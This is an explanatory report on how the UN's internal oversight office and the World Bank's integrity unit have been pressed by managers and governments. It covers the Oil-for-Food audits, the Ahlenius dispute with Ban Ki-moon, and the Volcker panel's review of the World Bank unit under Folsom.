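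Governments do contest UN appointments when the official has criticized them. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights is appointed in the same way as the head of OIOS but can serve a second four-year term, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of the July 2026 debate. Volker Türk had held the post since 2022 and had spoken out about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, among other issues. When Guterres proposed a second term for him, the Assembly agreed by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the ten that voted against, according to the United Nations' *Eightieth Session*.

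Guterres had written to the regional groups earlier that month. The African group had no objection, but several Latin American countries did, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *UN human rights chief faces opposition in vote to extend his term* (2026). The American representative, Jeff Bartos, warned before the vote that his government would reassess its participation and funding if the Assembly tolerated what he called procedural overreach. The Assembly overwhelmingly rejected a Russian proposal to extend Türk's term only to the end of 2026. After the vote, Ecuador, Iran and Paraguay expressed regret that delegations had too little time to consider the proposal to extend his term (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türk's term as UN human rights chief extended despite US warnings*, 2026).

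Türk won easily despite his critics, but the episode illustrates what renewal can involve for an official whose job includes displeasing governments. The head of OIOS mostly displeases managers, so a fight over her renewal would probably happen in private, when the Secretary-General decides whether to propose it. If he did not propose it, governments would not get to vote on it.

### What rotation does to the choice

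The rotation rule has held so far, as no two successive heads of OIOS have come from the same country. Rotation helps independence a little, because a head's government normally cannot fill the post next and so has less reason to use her tenure to prepare for its next candidate. It also narrows the field, since nationality may rule out an excellent candidate. Two heads have come from Asia, two from Western Europe, one from Canada and one from Africa. None has come from Latin America or Eastern Europe, and governments there could reasonably argue that their turn is overdue.

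Rotation also gives governments a self-interested reason to defend the fixed term, because each extra year for one head postpones everyone else's turn. Concern about nationality extends to the rest of the office. At a meeting in October 2024, the Group of 77 and China complained that 70 of OIOS's 280 staff came from four countries. The group, which includes Ndiaye's country, Senegal, did not openly object at that meeting to the delay that Ndiaye's extension caused.

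The UN is now recruiting a successor to Ndiaye as head of OIOS. The vacancy notice circulated by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *OIOS*, again offers a single five-year term. Shortlisted candidates go through an assessment, reference checks and screening for conflicts of interest and human rights concerns. OIOS's *Leadership* page still listed Ndiaye as head in early August 2026, a week after applications closed.

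Because of the extension, the choice falls in the last months of Guterres's tenure, which ends on 31 December 2026. Russia and Israel argued in July that he should leave the human rights post to the next Secretary-General. It may be better for the outgoing Secretary-General to choose the head of an oversight office, because a head who starts in October 2026 would serve until October 2031, almost all of the next Secretary-General's first five years, without owing that Secretary-General the job.

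### Why the Fund and the Bank are harder to judge

The IMF's rules provide for the problem the UN had in 2024. The Executive Board could use the optional extra year in an IEO Director's term as a short bridge without setting the rules aside. The limit is known in advance, and management has no formal part in the decision. But the Board set the limit and can change it, as it did with the Director's original term. At both the IMF and the UN, a fixed term protects the oversight office's director much better from the organization's executive head than from its governing body.

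The World Bank appointed Maria Thestrup head of INT in April 2026 without publishing a term, so governments outside the Board will not be able to tell whether she leaves early or stays too long. Ndiaye's extension at OIOS drew attention because Guterres had to ask for an exception to a written rule, whereas a World Bank president could keep or replace the head of INT without any public request.

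## How has the UN's oversight office been pressed by management and member states?

Managers and governments who found OIOS inconvenient have put pressure on its funding, access, mandate and hiring, which the rule on removing its head does not cover. No Secretary-General has publicly tried to dismiss a head of the office. The two best-documented disputes concerned the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq and who should run OIOS's investigations under Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon.

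### Oil-for-Food: 58 audits and a large gap

Iraq had been under international sanctions since 1990, and by the mid-1990s concern was growing about how its people were living. In 1996 the UN and Iraq set up the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and repairs. Iraq sold more than $67 billion worth of oil between 1997 and 2002. The UN held the money, but the Iraqi government negotiated directly with suppliers and took illegal surcharges and commissions on the contracts. The Office of the Iraq Programme, a UN department under Benon Sevan, managed the programme from New York. A Security Council sanctions committee approved the supply contracts.

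In April 2004, after allegations of corruption, the UN set up an Independent Inquiry Committee under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The following January the committee published 58 OIOS audit reports on the programme, which US congressional committees had been trying to obtain. GAO staff analysed them for a Senate subcommittee and counted 702 findings in 50 of the reports. The auditors had found that UN agencies bought diesel generators for an area where diesel was hard to get, and built a health centre on a site that flooded. About 3,200 new houses had stood empty for long periods because the agencies had not coordinated the services the houses needed.

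Of these 702 findings, 430 (61 per cent) were about Iraq's three northern governorates, where UN agencies did the work themselves. Those governorates received 13 per cent of the oil money. The centre and south, where the Iraqi government chose its own suppliers, received 59 per cent, almost $40 billion. OIOS did not examine how the Office of the Iraq Programme checked the government's contracts with those suppliers.

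Part of the explanation is that OIOS believed the contracts were outside its remit because the sanctions committee approved them. But Sevan's office also steered the auditors towards operations in the field and away from headquarters. In May 2002 it refused to pay for a risk assessment of the division that managed the programme, citing financial reasons. It could refuse because the programme ran on Iraqi oil money and not on the UN's regular budget, so its managers decided whether to fund audits of their own work. The inquiry recommended that OIOS's audit division submit its budgets and staffing for all activities directly to the General Assembly.

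OIOS had two auditors on the Oil-for-Food programme in 1996 and six in 2002 and 2003. The UN Board of Auditors suggested 12 auditors for every $1 billion of spending, and the inquiry used that ratio to calculate that the programme needed more than 160 at its height in 2000. The ratio is crude, since buying food in bulk probably takes fewer auditors per dollar than running field offices. But six is also low compared with the number OIOS assigned to peacekeeping. The inquiry found no instance of OIOS raising broad concerns about staffing with UN management.

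OIOS audit reports generally went only to the manager of the audited unit. In August 2000 OIOS proposed sending its Oil-for-Food reports to the Security Council as well. Sevan objected that this would compromise the division of work between internal and external auditors. The Deputy Secretary-General refused permission, and OIOS dropped the proposal.

### The auditors and the Compensation Commission

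A quarter of the oil money went to the UN Compensation Commission, a Security Council body that paid claims for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Panels of three expert commissioners resolved the claims. In 2002 the Commission challenged OIOS's right to audit this work and asked the UN's Office of Legal Affairs for an opinion. The lawyers concluded that auditors could check how the Commission computed its payments but could not review the parts of the panels' work that amounted to a legal process. OIOS answered that its mandate covered the use of all UN financial resources, and that the opinion would prevent any meaningful audit.

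The lawyers had a point, because auditors should not rehear cases that a panel has decided, and some of OIOS's objections were arguably legal. In December 2004 its auditors estimated that the Commission had overpaid by about $510 million by converting currencies at the exchange rate on the date of the loss. They thought the UN's financial rules called for the rate on the date of payment, but a panel might reasonably argue that the right date depends on what the compensation is for.

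In September 2002, OIOS auditors reported potential overpayments of $419 million to Kuwait, partly because of duplicate payments and calculation errors. The legal opinion allowed them to audit such errors, but the UN Compensation Commission treated many of the office's recommendations as beyond the scope of an audit and did not respond to them. According to OIOS, the Commission accepted about $3.3 million of the more than $500 million in reductions that the auditors recommended.

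### Investigators without visas

OIOS's investigators achieved less than its auditors. They received 39 complaints related to the programme between 1997 and 2003 and did little work on the few they took up, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). In May 2001 their director, Barbara Dixon, asked for money to station two investigators in the region. Twelve days later Sevan replied that he could not support the request, because the Iraqi government was complaining about the growing number of international staff.

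Iraq also controlled OIOS's access to the country through visas. In November 2000, Sevan asked the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Baghdad to press the government for visas so that OIOS could look into a complaint of sexual harassment. The coordinator reported the next day that Iraq had granted two. Iraq never let OIOS investigators in again. A year later, an investigator applied to visit northern Iraq to look into a complaint about UN-Habitat, the UN's housing agency. UN officials asked about his visa for more than a year without success, and OIOS investigated none of the eight complaints it received about UN-Habitat's work in Iraq. Iraq's refusals broke its agreement with the UN, which required it to issue such visas promptly.

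The quick success in 2000 suggests that Sevan could sometimes get visas when he tried, although a single case is weak evidence. Dixon recalled him telling her that he could not even get his own staff into the country. The inquiry criticised his office for being reluctant to obtain visas for investigators. It also found no sign in OIOS's files that the office had tried to investigate by other means when it could not get visas.

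Citing a shortage of money, OIOS investigators at least three times referred a complaint back to the office it concerned and left that office to investigate it. The Compensation Commission received one of these complaints and replied within two months that it had found no substance in it.

OIOS received few complaints, which the inquiry took as a sign of a "culture of non-reporting". UN staff had no duty to report fraud and no whistleblower protection if they did. The 1994 US law that pressed the UN to create OIOS had also called for procedures to prevent reprisals against people who complained or cooperated with investigators. According to the inquiry, the UN still had no whistleblower protection three years later, when the programme's oil sales began.

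### Obstruction or weakness?

The inquiry concluded that the failures of oversight were "not generally caused by deliberate actions to frustrate or deny full oversight" but by weaknesses in the oversight bodies' structure, independence, professional standards and resources. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions such as Sevan's refusals, which the inquiry did criticise. His reasons for refusing had some basis, as Iraq was objecting to foreign staff. But the UN had let him weigh those reasons against the case for investigating his own programme, which could lead to poor oversight even if he acted in good faith.

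At a press conference on the findings, Volcker said that the UN's "gatekeepers" in auditing, inspection and oversight seemed to lack clout, independence or staffing. He told the Security Council that the Council and the member states shared the blame with the Secretariat (UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005)).

When the audits came out, a spokesman for then Secretary-General Kofi Annan argued that they showed a dynamic auditing process within the UN. This was partly fair, since many of the 702 findings were specific and useful, but UN managers failed to act on a good number of them. The inquiry described an "avalanche" of reported problems to which the UN did not respond sufficiently or in time. More auditors would have helped with the unexamined contracts, but they could not have made managers act on the findings.

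Until 2004, governments had to rely on OIOS to decide which of its reports would interest them. That December, the General Assembly adopted resolution 59/272, which required OIOS to publish the titles and summaries of all its reports and to give any member state the original on request. The head of OIOS, but not the Secretary-General, may edit a report before releasing it or, in exceptional circumstances, withhold it.

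### The plan for another investigating body

On 14 July 2010, her last day as head of OIOS, Inga-Britt Ahlenius, a former auditor-general of Sweden, sent Ban a 50-page account of her term, which soon leaked. In *End of Assignment Report*, she alleged that Ban had tried to bring the office under his control. The report is openly hostile. She told him that the Secretariat was in decay and that some of his actions were "seriously reprehensible". But she also gave dates and quoted correspondence, and a UN tribunal later examined part of her story.

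In July 2007, seven months after Ban took office, his aide Won-soo Kim told Ahlenius that Ban was about to propose a "renewed investigative capacity" to a group of ambassadors. According to Ahlenius, this would be a "quasi-jurisdictional body", controlled by an internal supervisory committee, that cooperated fully with national law enforcement. She advised against it because the Assembly had just confirmed, after months of discussion, that investigations belonged in OIOS. Ban's office presented the idea anyway, first to the ambassadors and then to senior managers at a retreat in September.

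Ahlenius came to believe that one motive was frustration over leaks to the press. Ban's office had asked OIOS a couple of times to find the sources. She had refused because her investigators could not compel journalists to talk and she thought a search would look bad for a Secretary-General who had promised transparency. That autumn, by her account, Kim told her in an unpleasant meeting that investigations should come under the Secretary-General's authority.

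Ban's office then asked the Assembly for a comprehensive review of investigations across the UN. The Assembly recalled OIOS's mandate and asked for detailed terms of reference, written in close cooperation with OIOS, before deciding whether the review was needed. A draft that reached Ahlenius in March 2009 included a review of OIOS's own functions and reporting procedures. She thought managers who disliked having to release audit reports had slipped this in. She objected that only the Assembly reviews OIOS, and quoted the paragraph of resolution 59/272 that limits outside reviews of the office to the UN's external oversight bodies and anyone else the Assembly chooses. The argument had died down by the time she left.

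Angela Kane, the head of the UN's management department, denied the central charge, saying in July 2010 that it was "not correct" that Ban had tried to set up another investigative capacity, according to UN News' *Ban says constructive criticism welcome* (2010). Ahlenius's account is more detailed, and the Assembly's reply confirms that Ban's office asked for a review, but not that it planned a new body. The evidence for that plan is Ahlenius's memory and the notes she wrote at the time. Ban's office may well have floated an idea that it never formally proposed, in which case Kane could deny it without lying and Ahlenius could still have had good reason for alarm.

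OIOS did lose one group of investigators during this dispute, the Procurement Task Force, which investigated corruption in the UN's purchasing. Its head was Robert Appleton, a former US federal prosecutor (Cranston (2010), in *More Bad News for Ban Ki-moon*). Ahlenius recalled Ban telling senior managers in autumn 2007 that he had to keep the task force "for political reasons" but that investigations otherwise had to change. She took this to mean that some member states strongly wanted it to continue. The task force had been dissolved by early February 2009, when twelve of its former members wrote to Ban to recommend Appleton for a permanent job. Because it was temporary, it was easier to close than the investigations division, whose place in OIOS the Assembly has repeatedly confirmed.

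### The director's post that stayed empty

The post of director of OIOS's Investigations Division, a D-2 position just below the rank of assistant secretary-general, fell vacant in 2007. OIOS advertised it that December, including in *The Economist* and *Le Monde*, and received 73 applications. Its screeners judged four applicants qualified, all men. An external panel interviewed the four and unanimously recommended Appleton.

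Ahlenius believed she could appoint him herself. A January 1995 instruction from Boutros-Ghali's administration authorizes the head of OIOS to appoint staff "up to the D-2 level" as long as they serve only within the office. The instruction also entitled OIOS to its own review body for appointments, but on legal advice from Annan's time the office instead used the Senior Review Group, made up of senior managers whose departments OIOS audits and investigates. Ahlenius sent the group her recommendation in November 2008, and it told her to advertise more widely and submit three candidates, at least one of them a woman.

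Ahlenius asked Ban for a meeting, which his office arranged and then cancelled. She then went to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which in February 2009 unanimously urged that the vacancies be filled at once and reported the matter to the Assembly. The Deputy Secretary-General passed on Ban's displeasure that Ahlenius was "unduly" questioning his authority, and described the letter from the twelve investigators as part of what looked like undue pressure on him. A month earlier, Ban had invited all staff to bring him their complaints and speak freely.

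OIOS advertised again in March 2009 and attracted 69 applicants. The office interviewed four, two of them women, and the external panel again chose Appleton. This time the Senior Review Group suggested interviewing four more people. Ahlenius replied that three lacked the advanced law degree the post required and that the fourth had retired from a much lower grade. By her count, she asked Ban nine times to approve the appointment. When she left, he had neither approved it nor answered her April 2010 recommendation for a director of OIOS's evaluation division.

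The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to fill the vacancies under the "existing relevant provisions governing recruitment", but this did not settle the quarrel because the two sides disagreed about which provisions were relevant. Ahlenius relied on the 1995 instruction, while Ban's officials relied on the rules for everyone else.

### What Ban's office replied

Ban told his senior advisers that he regretted the leak and welcomed constructive criticism, but that the report contained significant inaccuracies. He said he had always told Ahlenius that she had full independence, but that independence did not mean "being above the rules that apply to all of us". He wanted at least three candidates, including at least one woman, for every senior appointment in every department.

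Catherine Pollard, the head of human resources, argued that OIOS had too few senior posts to justify its own review body, and that the Senior Review Group had reviewed all of the office's appointments at that grade. She added that Ban had recently filled another senior post in OIOS from a shortlist of three women and had chosen the one Ahlenius recommended. That choice weakens the claim that Ban wanted to control every appointment in the office. It is just as consistent with his caring about the number of women in senior posts and not wanting OIOS to be an exception.

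### The tribunal's ruling

Appleton took his case to the UN Dispute Tribunal, which hears employment complaints from staff and former staff. In August 2012, the tribunal ruled that the Senior Review Group had handled both selections unlawfully, according to the summary in the United Nations' *UNDT/2012/125, Appleton* (2012). The group had wrongly said that OIOS had not advertised the post widely. It had also insisted on three candidates, one of them a woman, even though Ban's policy allowed exceptions and OIOS had adequately explained why it had only one suitable candidate.

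Ahlenius had argued that the rule about three candidates came into force only in January 2009, after she had submitted Appleton's name. The judge pointed to a memorandum on gender balance that Ban had sent in April 2008, which gave Ban's officials more basis for their position than she acknowledged. The memorandum set out a serious but not absolute policy. The judge also held that the human resources office, not the hiring manager, was mainly responsible for finding qualified women.

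The ruling on authority partly favored each side. The judge found that the 1995 arrangements had deliberately transferred the power to select and appoint staff up to D-2 to the head of OIOS. But under the general rules on staff selection, a head who submits a recommendation to a review body outside her own office must leave the final decision to the Secretary-General. Because Ahlenius had used the Senior Review Group, the decision was Ban's. She had already conceded in her report that going to the group "under your watch was a mistake".

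The judge therefore held that Ban did not violate Appleton's rights by not selecting him, but that Ahlenius had breached his right to fair treatment by not telling him the outcome. The tribunal thought he would very probably have got the job if the Senior Review Group had made no errors. But he had not tried to limit his loss by applying for similar jobs, and the tribunal awarded him $30,000 for stress and anxiety. The UN Appeals Tribunal dismissed his appeal in June 2013, as Lee reported in *At UN, Appeal of Appleton Dismissed, Ahlenius Echo*.

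### The levers, and what the fixed term was worth

| Lever | What happened | Who used it | Did the fixed term help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Sevan's office refused to fund a risk assessment and resident investigators | A programme manager | No |
| Access | Iraq refused visas | A member state | No |
| Mandate | Lawyers limited audits of the Compensation Commission | The Commission and the UN's legal office | A little: OIOS disputed the opinion and kept auditing |
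| Mandate | Ban's office proposed changes to investigations | The Secretary-General's office | Yes |
| Hiring | The post of investigations director stayed empty | The Senior Review Group and the Secretary-General | It let Ahlenius protest but also set a date for her to leave |
| Publicity | The Deputy Secretary-General kept audits from the Security Council | Senior management | No: the Assembly later opened the reports to governments |

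Ahlenius's fixed term protected her most in the fight over the mandate. By her account, Ban gave his other under-secretaries-general two-year contracts and then extended them a year at a time, and she was the only member of his senior team he had not chosen. She refused to sign parts of the performance agreement he required of his managers, took her complaint to the audit committee and told the Assembly in a published report that the vacancy worried her. Ban was displeased, but she kept her job. A manager waiting for another one-year extension would have found these steps much riskier. Some colleagues still spoke up, but she wrote that when several questioned a plan to move staff between duty stations in December 2009, Ban told the meeting that those who did not like it should leave.

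Ahlenius's fixed term may not be the only reason she was stubborn. She was 71 when she left the UN and probably had no next job to protect, so she might have been just as stubborn on a renewable contract.

Ahlenius's fixed term worked in management's favour while the post was empty. Her July 2010 departure date was known from 2005, and 31 months, more than half her term, passed between the first advertisement and her departure. Ban's office could block Appleton by leaving her letters unanswered until she had gone, whereas rejecting him would have required a reason that she could challenge. A rule that let the head's choice take effect unless the Secretary-General objected in writing within, say, 60 days would have removed this advantage.

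Two heads of OIOS, Karl Theodor Paschke and then Dileep Nair, served under the same rules during Oil-for-Food. Their security in office did not get them more auditors or visas, and as far as the inquiry could find, the office never complained openly that it was short of staff. When the Deputy Secretary-General refused to let the audits go to the Security Council, OIOS could have reported the refusal to the General Assembly, where governments might have overruled her. Job security left the head of OIOS free to do this, but the rules did not require it.

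Ahlenius's power to choose directors had a weaker legal basis than the rules on her term and removal, which held. Those rules are in a General Assembly resolution, which only the Assembly can set aside. Her power over appointments came from an administrative instruction, and the Deputy Secretary-General reminded her during the dispute that a Secretary-General could amend it. Ahlenius agreed, but answered that member states would notice. The power now stops at D-1, one grade below the directors she tried to hire, which seems to settle the dispute in the Secretary-General's favour.

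## What happened when the World Bank's investigators answered to its President?

While Ahlenius was fighting the UN Secretary-General over who controlled investigations, critics of the World Bank worried that the head of INT was too close to the President she reported to. Suzanne Rich Folsom, an ethics lawyer, ran the unit from 2005 to 2008 while also holding the title of Counselor to the President. Disputes over INT in those years led to an outside review whose conclusions still shape the unit.

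### From a complaint to a debarment

Bank staff and members of the public can report suspected fraud or corruption to INT. In fiscal year 2020 it received 2,598 complaints, according to the aid-sector website DevelopmentAid. It opened 429 preliminary investigations of outside parties and 46 full ones, or about one full investigation for every 56 complaints. Fourteen of the full investigations concerned projects in Africa.

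INT's staff choose which cases to pursue. Paul Volcker, who reviewed INT in 2007 after leading the Oil-for-Food inquiry, said that its investigators took the cases that mattered most, in money or otherwise, and sent many of the rest back to the division concerned. This gives the head of INT a lot of discretion, and outsiders will probably never hear of a case she declines to open.

Investigators rely on inspection rights that the Bank writes into its contracts, according to the National Law Review. They look for bribery, fraud, collusion between bidders, coercion and obstruction of the investigation. In a typical example Volcker gave, investigators looked closely at the long series of small purchases that many Bank projects involve and found the same companies bidding under different names but with the same telephone numbers and relatives.

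If INT concludes that misconduct is more likely than not, it takes the case to the Office of Suspension and Debarment. That office decides for itself whether the misconduct occurred and sets a sanction. The firm can accept the decision or appeal to the Sanctions Board, whose ruling is final. Other cases end in a settlement.

Under an agreement of April 2010, four other development banks (the African, Asian and Inter-American banks and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development) generally exclude any firm that the World Bank has debarred, provided the debarment is public and lasts more than a year. No national court takes part. Debarment can be devastating for companies that rely on projects funded by these banks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *World Bank’s outgoing integrity chief leaves ‘indelible mark’ on MDB enforcement*. To end its debarment, a firm may have to set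 up a compliance programme that satisfies the Bank.

In fiscal year 2020 the Bank temporarily suspended 30 firms and 8 individuals as a result of INT's investigations. According to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Bank's annual report, complaints rose in the year to June 2025, while the number of sanctions held steady and settlements continued.

### When the suspect works for the Bank

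The Office of Suspension and Debarment and the Sanctions Board have no part in INT's cases against Bank staff. The Vice President for Human Resources decides whether the employee committed misconduct and sets the penalty. An employee who disagrees can go to the Bank's internal court, the World Bank Administrative Tribunal. In one case (World Bank Administrative Tribunal, 2020), an employee of the International Finance Corporation, the Bank's private-sector arm, argued that his penalties had come too late under the staff rules and that INT's investigation had violated his right to due process.

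A firm's case can go before two bodies that are separate from both INT and the project's managers, whereas a senior manager makes the first decision in a staff case. The Tribunal protects accused employees, but it hears complaints from staff, so a decision to let a colleague off would not normally reach it. Member states have more reason to worry about undue leniency than about excessive severity.

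### Folsom's two jobs

James Wolfensohn made Folsom his Counselor in 2003. His successor, Paul Wolfowitz, a former US deputy defence secretary, appointed her acting head of INT in October 2005 and confirmed her in January 2006, and she kept the title of Counselor. Her ties to the Republican Party raised questions because Wolfowitz was already being criticized for relying on advisers from the Pentagon and the White House, according to a Reuters report in the NZ Herald. He resigned in June 2007 over a promotion for his companion.

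The conflict was also about corruption policy. Wolfowitz pushed the issue harder than Wolfensohn had, and many Bank staff disliked the result. In Washington in October 2007, Volcker described people who had spent years developing projects and resented investigators who arrived late and called the work corrupt (Brookings transcript, *The World Bank at a Crossroads*, 2007).

The dispute reached a crisis over India. INT found corruption in some health projects there, and three or four people at the Bank, including the investigators and Wolfowitz, separately gave the Indian government conflicting messages about it, which understandably upset the Indians. The Bank did not tell the British government about the investigation, although Britain had put more money into those projects than the Bank had. Britain was also among the governments resisting what they saw as excesses in the Bank's anti-corruption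 work, and by Volcker's account the strategy that emerged from the Board was weaker than the one Wolfowitz had wanted.

On 16 February 2007 Wolfowitz, in consultation with the Executive Board, appointed a panel under Volcker to review INT. Volcker had once talked vaguely with Wolfowitz about an outside body to review the Bank's anti-corruption work, but he learned of his appointment from the *Financial Times*. The Board proposed three of the other five members, including John Vereker, formerly the top official in Britain's aid ministry, whom Volcker regarded as in effect the British representative. Volcker added John Githongo, a Kenyan anti-corruption campaigner, and Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric. The President therefore did not choose the panel alone, which matters for judging its advice about his powers.

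### What the panel found

In their September 2007 report, Volcker, Gaviria and colleagues judged INT's investigators competent and dedicated. The unit's strong critics inside the Bank told Volcker that they had no complaint about the technical quality of its investigations, but they objected to how it dealt with everyone else.

The panel thought the Bank handled cases worst after an investigation ended, because no single person was in charge of the response. It recommended making a managing director, one of the President's senior deputies, responsible for a plan covering relations with the borrowing country, changes to lending and lessons for other projects. It also wanted a unit inside INT, with staff who knew the Bank's operations, to help managers prevent fraud. The panel said governments that helped pay for a project should hear about an investigation if they needed to act quickly to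 protect their money.

*Independent Panel Review of The World Bank Group* (Volcker, Gaviria and colleagues, 2007) made four recommendations about INT's place in the Bank. The head of INT should become a Vice President and give up the role of Counselor. She should continue to report directly to the President. The Audit Committee of the Executive Board should oversee INT and help it contribute to the Bank's wider anti-corruption strategy. A small board of outside experts should protect INT's independence and hold it to account.

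The panel also wanted the Bank to move staff cases that did not involve fraud or corruption to another office, so that they would not distract INT from its main work. It had received a number of complaints about how INT treated staff, but in a summary for the press it called the unit's procedures "generally reasonable and fair" (Independent Review Panel, 2007). It proposed improvements of detail, covering when investigators could read staff emails, how they conducted interviews and whether accused staff could see the final report.

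### Why the panel kept the line to the President

Volcker said that investigating bodies typically report to the head of an organization. He also wanted the head of INT to have a position of administrative strength, because INT had to confront managers who ran large lending programmes. He discussed putting INT, internal audit, the ethics office and whistleblowing under one senior official, who would be "sitting on the lap of the president". The panel left that decision to the Bank, but the idea shows that Volcker saw closeness to the President as a source of power over operating managers.

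He thought the Counselor title was a different matter, because it suggested that Folsom also had influence with the President on subjects outside her investigations. Nobody seemed sure what the title meant. The panel expected that without it, the head of INT would keep the access she needed as an investigator but no longer appear to be a political adviser.

INT could have reported to the Executive Board instead, but Volcker doubted that the Board's members could manage an investigative unit well. They are government officials, and he thought their first loyalty was probably to their governments. A director faced with a report about corruption in his own country, or in another he represents, could accept the findings or, as Volcker put it, "turn defensive". This was probably why the panel wanted outsiders to watch over INT.

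Volcker's argument about the Board is persuasive for a unit that investigates named contractors and officials in member countries, but weaker for the IMF's evaluators, who study policies and rarely accuse anyone. The panel's solution protected INT better from operating managers and governments than from the President. The outside board could only advise, and the Audit Committee that would hear its concerns consists of the same directors whose loyalties Volcker had questioned.

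### What the critics thought the panel missed

The Government Accountability Project (GAP), a Washington group that defends whistleblowers, published its review of INT a week before Volcker's. It had also leaked documents about the promotion of Wolfowitz's companion. GAP said confidential sources had come to it because they did not trust INT. It said the unit had lost touch with the rest of the Bank and that INT's own staff felt intimidated. Unnamed interviewees complained of breaches of confidentiality, suppressed evidence and a presumption of guilt in some cases. GAP called Folsom's two roles a conflict of interest.

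A Bank spokesman, David Theis, said that the allegations rested on "unfounded rumours and baseless insinuations" and regretted what he called unwarranted personal attacks.

GAP's Beatrice Edwards thought INT's problems were structural, by which she mainly meant its isolation. She told the journalist Lucien Chauvin that INT depended on operations staff to tell it about corruption, and then had trouble getting them to apply what it learned (Chauvin, in *Mind the GAP*). The panel's prevention unit was meant to fix much the same problem. GAP and the panel largely agreed on this point and on the Counselor title, but GAP was much more critical of how INT was run internally.

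By 2010 GAP was arguing that the panel's remedies were not enough. INT staff had told it informally that under Folsom the unit became a "plumbers' unit" for stopping leaks that embarrassed Wolfowitz. If so, the fault lay partly in the reporting line to the President, which the panel had kept. Even without the Counselor title, a head of INT can want to please the President who appointed her, and that President can care more about leaks than about bribes. This is an inference from GAP's evidence. GAP did not propose changing the reporting line, and its public statements objected more to how Folsom used the post.

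Mark Weisbrot, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, told Chauvin that the Bank answered only to the US Treasury and that its other members did not really matter. If he was right, moving INT from the President to the Board would have changed little. But governments on the Board had recently weakened the anti-corruption strategy of an American president of the Bank, so the other members evidently had some influence.

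### The allegations about the panel's witnesses

In December 2009 the World Bank Administrative Tribunal ruled in *AV v. International Bank for Reconstruction and Development* on complaints from sixteen current and former INT staff. They were contesting the Bank's August 2008 decision not to give them everything they had asked for, which implies that management had already accepted part of their case.

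In April 2010, GAP used the rulings to support a complaint about Folsom to the Washington, D.C., Bar. The complaint alleged that a member of the Volcker panel had secretly told her which INT staff criticised her to the panel and what they said, and that she then retaliated against them. GAP quoted the Bank's own witness, who testified that Folsom had described these conversations to him, named the panel member and said that one of her critics would never get promoted (Government Accountability Project's *Bar Complaint Charges Former World Bank Official with Ethics Violations* (2010)).

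GAP also alleged that Folsom had misled the panel about how she managed the unit. It quoted testimony from another ruling that she had introduced standard performance agreements for investigators late in the review year, without warning the staff, because she wanted to show the agreements to the panel.

The testimony deserves some weight because the witness appeared for the Bank and had no obvious reason to help its opponents. But what he said about the informant was secondhand, based on what he said Folsom had told him. The Tribunal calls Folsom only "Ms. X", and the case was against the Bank, not her. According to GAP, the judges upheld the staff's complaints and held her responsible for the disorder in the unit. GAP put the Bank's total bill, including a seventeenth ruling in a related case, at more than $2 million.

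GAP's press release contains no reply from Folsom, whose known public comments are older and concern the panel's report. In September 2007 she said she intended to stay in her job and hoped the Bank "embraces the findings", according to a press report quoted on the blog *Volcker's Folsom World Bank Blues* (2007). The new President, Robert Zoellick, praised her work at the time and said he would keep her as head of INT but would probably end her role as Counselor. She left in January 2008. GAP says Zoellick forced her out for leaking confidential documents to the press.

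If the allegations are true, some witnesses may have been punished for their honesty, and others may have said less than they knew. Volcker had noticed that the Bank's foreign staff were insecure because losing their jobs could mean having to leave the United States. That would make threats to their careers especially effective.

The informant would have done the most damage to the panel's findings about management inside INT, which relied on what staff were willing to say. The panel's advice on the reporting line depended mainly on arguments about managers and governments, and the informant does not affect whether those arguments are sound. The panel also recommended abolishing Folsom's second role, so her influence over its conclusions evidently had limits. Even so, the Bank had good reason to check whether the panel had missed anything. By mid-2010, management had done nothing to re-examine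 the recommendations, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank’s anti-corruption “charade”* (2010).

INT staff may still have feared reprisal after Folsom left. An April 2009 press release published by Common Dreams (2009) drew on a Bank report in which INT staff mentioned fear of reprisal more than the staff of any other unit. It is unclear how many of them were referring to her tenure and how many to the period after it.

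### What the Bank adopted

An internal working group broadly endorsed all the panel's recommendations, and management announced in January 2008 that it would carry them out, although the Board had discussed them only informally by then. Zoellick confirmed that the head of INT would become a Vice President, and the Bank promised an advisory board of international experts and a unit to help staff prevent fraud, according to the World Bank (2008). The unit was to have seven people. The Bank also agreed to publish its investigation reports with sensitive details removed, but not managers' action plans in response (*World Bank Details Disclosure Plan for Fraud, Corruption Reports*, 2008). Outsiders therefore could not easily check whether managers had acted on INT's findings.

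Leonard McCarthy became the first integrity Vice President in June 2008. He had run South Africa's Directorate of Special Operations, an investigating and prosecuting unit known as the Scorpions. INT now investigates staff only for fraud and corruption, as the panel wanted. It still reports to the President, and the Audit Committee still oversees it.

The Independent Advisory Board may still exist on paper, but there is little public sign that it is active. The Bank set it up in September 2008 to advise on INT's policies and on its dealings with the rest of the Bank. In December 2025, the World Bank's *Policy Documents* web page still described the board as also advising the President and the Audit Committee on INT's performance, but the entry listed no members, meetings or reports. INT's own description of its oversight names the President and the Audit Committee but not the board. The Bank's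 latest advertisement for the head of INT lists the people the head must work with and does not mention the board either.

The advisory board was the panel's main answer to the objection that INT had nobody independent to turn to. If the board has lapsed, INT now has the reporting line to the President that Volcker defended, but not the outside protection he thought should go with it.

### The change of head in 2026

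Mouhamadou Diagne, who had led INT since 2020, left at the end of 2025. The Bank's advertisement for his successor closed in mid-December, so a gap was almost inevitable. Lisa Rosen was acting head from January until the Bank named Maria Thestrup on 29 April 2026. Thestrup, a Danish lawyer, had been in charge of ethics, risk and compliance at Gavi, an international organization that funds vaccines. She had also held senior posts at a drug company and the International Committee of the Red Cross, according to the World Bank (2026).

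The advertisement offered a four-year term, which the announcement did not mention. Governments can therefore use spring 2030 as an approximate end date when judging whether she has left early. A copy of the advertisement, the World Bank's *Vice President of Integrity*, gives no rules on dismissal or reappointment. Diagne stayed for more than five years, which, if he had the same term, suggests that the Bank can renew or extend it.

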